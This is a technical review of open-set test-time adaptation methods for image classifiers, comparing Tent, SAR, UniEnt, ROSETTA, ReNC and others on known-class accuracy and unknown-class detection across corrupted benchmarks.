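Most papers on open-set adaptation focus on known-class accuracy. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both known-class accuracy and detection of unknown classes. Each batch was half known-class and half unknown-class images, with the same types of corruption applied to both. For CIFAR-10-C, the unknown classes came from SVHN-C (corrupted photographs of house numbers) or from the more similar CIFAR-100-C. They used the highest severity and reset the model after each of the 15 corruptions.

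They compared Tent and SAR with three methods designed for open-set streams:

- OSTTA is the filter by Lee, Das and colleagues, which skips images whose original class has lost probability during adaptation.
- SoTTA learns only from confident predictions.
- UniEnt lowers entropy on images it takes for known and raises it on the others.

On CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C as the unknown classes, known-class images had a similar entropy distribution under every method, but the entropy of the SVHN-C house numbers differed between methods. Under most methods, house numbers did not clearly outnumber known-class images even at high entropy. UniEnt separated the two groups most, and SoTTA made the model even more confident about house numbers than Tent did.

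The last two columns below use the entropy threshold that maximizes the average of known-class accuracy and the share of unknown-class images rejected. Rejecting every image would give an average of 50%. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Known-class accuracy, no rejection | Known-class accuracy, with threshold | Unknown-class images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 77.9 | 79.5 | 81.7 | – | – |
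| Tent | 70.0 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 70.2 | 59.8 |
| SAR | 80.9 | 75.2 | 85.5 | 66.1 | 78.5 |
| OSTTA | 74.5 | 79.9 | 85.1 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| SoTTA | 68.1 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 73.0 | 44.0 |
| UniEnt | 87.2 | 61.3 | 84.6 | 65.2 | 89.5 |

Known-class accuracy varies by less than 2 points among the adapted models, while AUROC for detecting unknown classes varies by 19 points. SoTTA has the highest accuracy and the worst detection. Tent and OSTTA detect unknown classes worse than the unadapted model does.

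Raising the entropy threshold accepts more images, which increases known-class accuracy but lowers the share of unknown-class images rejected. For UniEnt, the loss in rejection outweighs the gain in accuracy once the threshold passes 0.1 of the maximum entropy, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.95 with ten classes. Even at its best threshold, UniEnt loses 19 points of known-class accuracy. That may be reasonable when half the stream is unknown, but probably not when unknown classes are rare. If the same rates held for 10,000 images of which 100 were unknown, UniEnt would reject 90 of the unknown images but also lose about 1,900 correct answers.

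Thresholds tuned on four other corruptions were the same as those tuned on the test corruptions, so a threshold may carry over from one corruption to another. Tuning a threshold still requires examples of unknown classes, and an operator may not know what those will look like.

UniEnt's advantage also depends on the data. With CIFAR-100-C as the unknown classes, its AUROC was 81.5% against Tent's 77.0%, but its FPR95 was worse (79.4% against 75.1%). On ImageNet-C mixed half and half with ImageNet-O-C, which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes, every network with batch normalization had an AUROC between 41% and 50%. An AUROC below 50% means the model tends to be more confident about unknown objects than known ones. The unadapted model was already below 50%, at 43.5%, probably because the creators of ImageNet-O selected images that an ImageNet network had misclassified with high confidence.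 SAR on a vision transformer reached 68.5%. When the known classes came from ImageNet-R and the unknown ones from ImageNet-O, SoTTA had the highest AUROC, at 78.0%, and UniEnt had only 39.2%.

The share of unknown-class images matters too. As it rose from 25% to 75% of each ImageNet-C batch, known-class accuracy fell from 36.7% to 32.4% for UniEnt and from 29.6% to 18.4% for SAR on a network with batch normalization. For most methods, this share seems to matter more than whether unknown-class images are mixed with known ones or kept in separate batches. Li and Shelhamer conclude that mixing causes most of the harm, because they found smaller declines when they then put unknown-class images in separate batches. But they used one to three unknown batches for each known batch, which correspond to shares of 50% to 75%, and at equal shares the accuracy is nearly the same. At 75%, UniEnt had 32.4%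 with mixed batches and 32.5% with separate ones, and OSTTA had 35.0% and 35.1%. SAR at 50% is an exception, with 26.3% for mixed batches and 13.9% for separate ones.

### Filtering inputs before the update

If unknown-class images corrupt the updates, the obvious remedy is to leave them out, but they are hard to recognize. Li and Shelhamer tested each method's own filter on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C, counting a known-class image as correct only if the filter kept it and the model classified it correctly.

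| Filter | Known-class accuracy (%) | Unknown-class images filtered out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| OSTTA | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| SoTTA | 61.4 | 68.0 |
| UniEnt | 68.5 | 77.0 |

OSTTA's filter does little better than chance here. It relies on adaptation lowering the model's confidence in unknown-class inputs, which Dong and colleagues point out may not happen in models that combine several kinds of input. SoTTA's filter removes two thirds of the house numbers, yet the adapted model separates the groups worst of all. One likely reason is that a confidence filter lets through the unknown-class images the model is most confident about, and training on them reinforces these mistakes.

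A model can also learn to reject unknown classes without any filter if its output allows "none of these". Li and Shelhamer replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, so each class has its own probability and all of them can be low at once. Lowering the entropy of each yes-or-no prediction pushes positive logits up and negative ones down. An image with only negative logits therefore moves toward rejection, whereas minimizing the softmax entropy would have moved it toward one of the classes.

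Switching to a sigmoid raised Tent's AUROC for detecting unknown classes from 70.0% to 83.0%, with almost the same known-class accuracy. The last layer has to be retrained on the original data, though, because swapping the function without retraining cut accuracy on clean images from 93.9% to 89.3%. The sigmoid also lowered Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.0% to 33.3%. Li and Shelhamer did not measure its effect on calibration.

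### Raising entropy on suspected unknowns

UniEnt treats the suspected unknown-class images as a second training signal. It gives each image a score, fits two Gaussian distributions to the scores, and assigns the image to one of them. Accounts of the score differ. Li and Shelhamer describe it as the similarity to the nearest class prototype (a vector that represents a class), while Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, describe it as the energy. With A for the images assigned to the known classes and B for the rest, the loss is

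$$L = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}H(p_i) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}H(p_i) \;-\; \lambda_2\,H(\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch. The last term keeps the model from predicting one class for everything.

A hard assignment gives a borderline image the same influence as a clear one. AEO, the method of Dong and colleagues, weights each image by how far its normalized entropy H lies from a threshold α:

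$$W = \tanh\bigl(\beta\,(H-\alpha)\bigr), \qquad L = -W\,H$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 4, an image with an entropy of 0.2 gets a weight of −0.83, so the step lowers its entropy. An image with an entropy of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.92, so the step raises its entropy. At 0.55 the weight is only 0.20, and the image has little effect. The step works this way only if the code treats W as a constant. If gradients also flow through W, the step raises entropy for images at the threshold and for some below it.

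On the kitchen actions, AEO lowered FPR95 to 48.7% and raised AUROC to 85.6%, compared with 66.1% and 78.3% for UniEnt. AEO also makes the video and audio predictions agree on suspected known actions and disagree on the others, but its entropy weighting alone reached 50.1% and 84.9%. Most of the benefit should therefore not require several kinds of input. Over ten rounds of another action dataset without a reset, AEO's average FPR95 was 50.5%, down from 66.8% after one round, while Tent's rose from 85.2% to 97.0% and UniEnt's from 75.6% to 80.3%.

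Most of the improvement in detecting unknown classes can come from choosing carefully which predictions to sharpen, rather than from raising entropy. On Kinetics-100-C, a dataset with corrupted video and sound, READ reached an FPR95 of 56.2% by concentrating on lowering the entropy of confident predictions. That was close to AEO's 54.1% and far better than UniEnt's 68.6%.

### ROSETTA: replacing entropy maximization

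Zhao and colleagues argued in April 2026 that raising and lowering entropy interfere with each other because no detector reliably separates known from unknown classes. They tested several detectors on mixed streams. Even the best possible threshold, chosen using the true labels, sorted only 76.0% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 67.1% on ImageNet-C. A mixture of Gaussians, which needs no labels, sorted 74.7% and 55.4% correctly. At 75% accuracy, 50 images in a batch of 200 are sorted wrongly, so the model becomes more certain about some images from unknown classes, such as house numbers, and less certain about some from known classes, such as trucks.

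Their second argument concerns the length of the feature vector a that enters the final layer. Leaving out a constant term, the logit of class k is

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta_k,$$

where $w_k$ holds the layer's fixed weights for that class and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Entropy minimization can raise confidence by making a longer, without turning it toward the right class. On CIFAR-10-C mixed with SVHN-C, the features of all inputs grew steadily during adaptation, so their length became less useful for telling known from unknown.

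Their method, ROSETTA, still lowers entropy on the suspected known images, but replaces the entropy-raising term with two others:

$$L_{ang}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,\mu_{c_i})\bigr), \qquad L_{norm}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\lVert a_i\rVert_1$$

The first loss term turns the features of each suspected known image toward the prototype μ of its predicted class. The prototypes start as the final layer's weights and move slowly with the data. The second term shrinks the features of suspected unknowns, which lowers all their logits. If all features shrank in proportion, this would act like a higher temperature, so a known image mistaken for an unknown would lose confidence but keep its predicted class. The actual penalty shrinks small and large features by the same amount, so it only approximates this effect.

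Each cell gives known-class accuracy, AUROC and FPR95 (%). The unknown classes are SVHN-C for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-O-C for ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.7 / 77.9 / 79.5 | 28.2 / 49.6 / 94.7 |
| New statistics only | 84.2 / 80.4 / 76.8 | 43.6 / 55.9 / 93.4 |
| Tent | 79.4 / 65.4 / 95.9 | 45.8 / 51.3 / 96.5 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3 / 92.3 / 36.7 | 47.5 / 56.3 / 95.2 |
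| Tent with ROSETTA | 84.3 / 93.8 / 29.9 | 48.0 / 57.4 / 95.1 |

UniEnt provides most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C, and ROSETTA adds a little. With OSTTA instead of Tent as the base method, a softer version of UniEnt detected unknown classes better than ROSETTA, with an AUROC of 97.4% against 96.1%. On ImageNet-C, every method accepts more than 93% of unknown-class images as known, so none is reliable enough for an operator to use there. Recomputing the normalization statistics has the lowest FPR95 on that dataset.

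The ablation also shows that ROSETTA still gives up a little known-class accuracy for better detection. On CIFAR-10-C, lowering entropy only on the suspected known images gave 85.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 81.8%, already far above Tent. The angular term raised accuracy to 85.7% and AUROC to 85.6%. Adding the penalty on feature length then raised AUROC to 93.8% but lowered accuracy to 84.3%. The penalty had the same effect on CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

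UniEnt's AUROC is 92.3% here and 87.2% in the June study, although the unadapted models have almost identical results. Li and Shelhamer reset the model after each corruption. Tent's much lower accuracy in this table suggests that Zhao and colleagues did not, which would have given UniEnt longer to separate the groups.

### The neural-collapse method of August 2026

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, look for a better filter in the geometry of trained networks. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class contract around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average. The weights can therefore serve as prototypes without any access to the training data. The method, ReNC,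 processes each batch as follows:

1. Score each image by its distance from the nearest prototype, with $z_i$ for the image's features and $c_j$ for the prototype of class j:

$$s_i = 1-\max_j \cos(z_i, c_j)$$

2. Choose the threshold that splits the batch into the two most compact groups of scores, and treat the group with higher scores as unknown.
3. On the remaining images, lower the entropy and pull each feature vector toward its nearest prototype. A further term keeps the average prediction close to equal shares for all classes.
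4. Move each prototype that has images in the batch toward their average, and leave the others alone.

In the next table, each cell gives known-class accuracy, counting rejected images as wrong, and then the share of unknown-class images rejected (%).

| Method | CIFAR-10-C with SVHN | CIFAR-10-C with CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C with SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.5 / 90.9 | 61.3 / 76.6 | 11.6 / 82.0 |
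| Tent | 70.8 / 82.9 | 69.2 / 74.1 | 17.3 / 78.8 |
| UniEnt | 68.5 / 80.3 | 68.8 / 73.5 | 14.8 / 82.9 |
| ReNC | 77.0 / 91.5 | 70.3 / 75.1 | 36.7 / 97.9 |

ReNC is best on ImageNet-C by a wide margin, but the unknown classes there are house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet's classes. When the unknown classes resemble the known ones, as in the middle column, ReNC is only about a point better than Tent. Lin and colleagues report that UniEnt and OSTTA did worse than Tent on nearly all their benchmarks. That comparison favours Tent, because they used ReNC's filter to remove suspected unknowns before running Tent.

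The premise also fits some networks better than others. On a measure of how tightly features cluster around their class averages, where lower means closer to neural collapse, a CIFAR-10 network scored 0.17 and an ImageNet network 2.33. ReNC's largest gains were on ImageNet-C, so they may come more from the moving prototypes than from neural collapse. The method could also cause trouble in deployment. Its threshold always divides a batch into two groups, so it will reject some known-class images even when the batch contains no unknowns. The term that encourages equal class shares is a poor fit for a camera that sees only a few of the classes.

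UniEnt similarly loses accuracy when the stream has no unknown classes. In the June study, its known-class accuracy on CIFAR-10-C alone was 83.8%, compared with 87.9% for Tent.

### What calibration on known classes says about detection

ECE compares confidence with accuracy only on inputs from known classes, so a low ECE does not show that the model is less confident about unknown ones. A model that gives every known-class input a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of them has an ECE of zero. If it also gives every unknown-class input a confidence of 0.8, a detector based on confidence does no better than chance, and if half the stream comes from unknown classes, only 40% of the model's predictions are right.

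A model with a poor ECE can still detect unknown classes well, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs. As with abstention, applying one temperature to all inputs can greatly worsen or improve calibration but has little effect on that ranking. Methods that change the ranking, such as COME, can improve detection.

Sheng and colleagues tested how well adapted CLIP models detect unknown classes by removing half of the class names from each of their ten specialized datasets and treating images of those classes as unknown. To show how closely AUROC and ECE are related, the table lists the average AUROC for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder next to the ECE they measured with all classes present.

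| Method | ECE (points) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 5.7 | 66.2 |
| C-TPT | 6.6 | 65.6 |
| TPT | 11.3 | 64.6 |
| R-TPT | 11.3 | 63.6 |
| MTA | 12.2 | 63.5 |
| RLCF | 20.3 | 62.1 |
| TPS | 21.2 | 65.1 |

RLCF adapts CLIP using a second CLIP model as a judge. Except for TPS, methods in this table with higher ECE have lower AUROC, which makes sense if the same sharpening affects both. TPS has almost twice TPT's ECE but detects unknown classes slightly better, so ECE is not a reliable basis for choosing a detector.

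Adaptation lowered the average AUROC by 1 to 4 points, a small loss given how weak detection already was. The unadapted model was more confident about an unknown-class image than a known-class one in about a third of pairs. On aircraft models, its AUROC was 31%, so it was usually more confident about aircraft missing from its class list than about those on it. An operator running adapted CLIP can take the class from the adapted prediction and use the unadapted confidence to decide whether to reject the image. This avoids the loss from adaptation, but the original scores are still weak.
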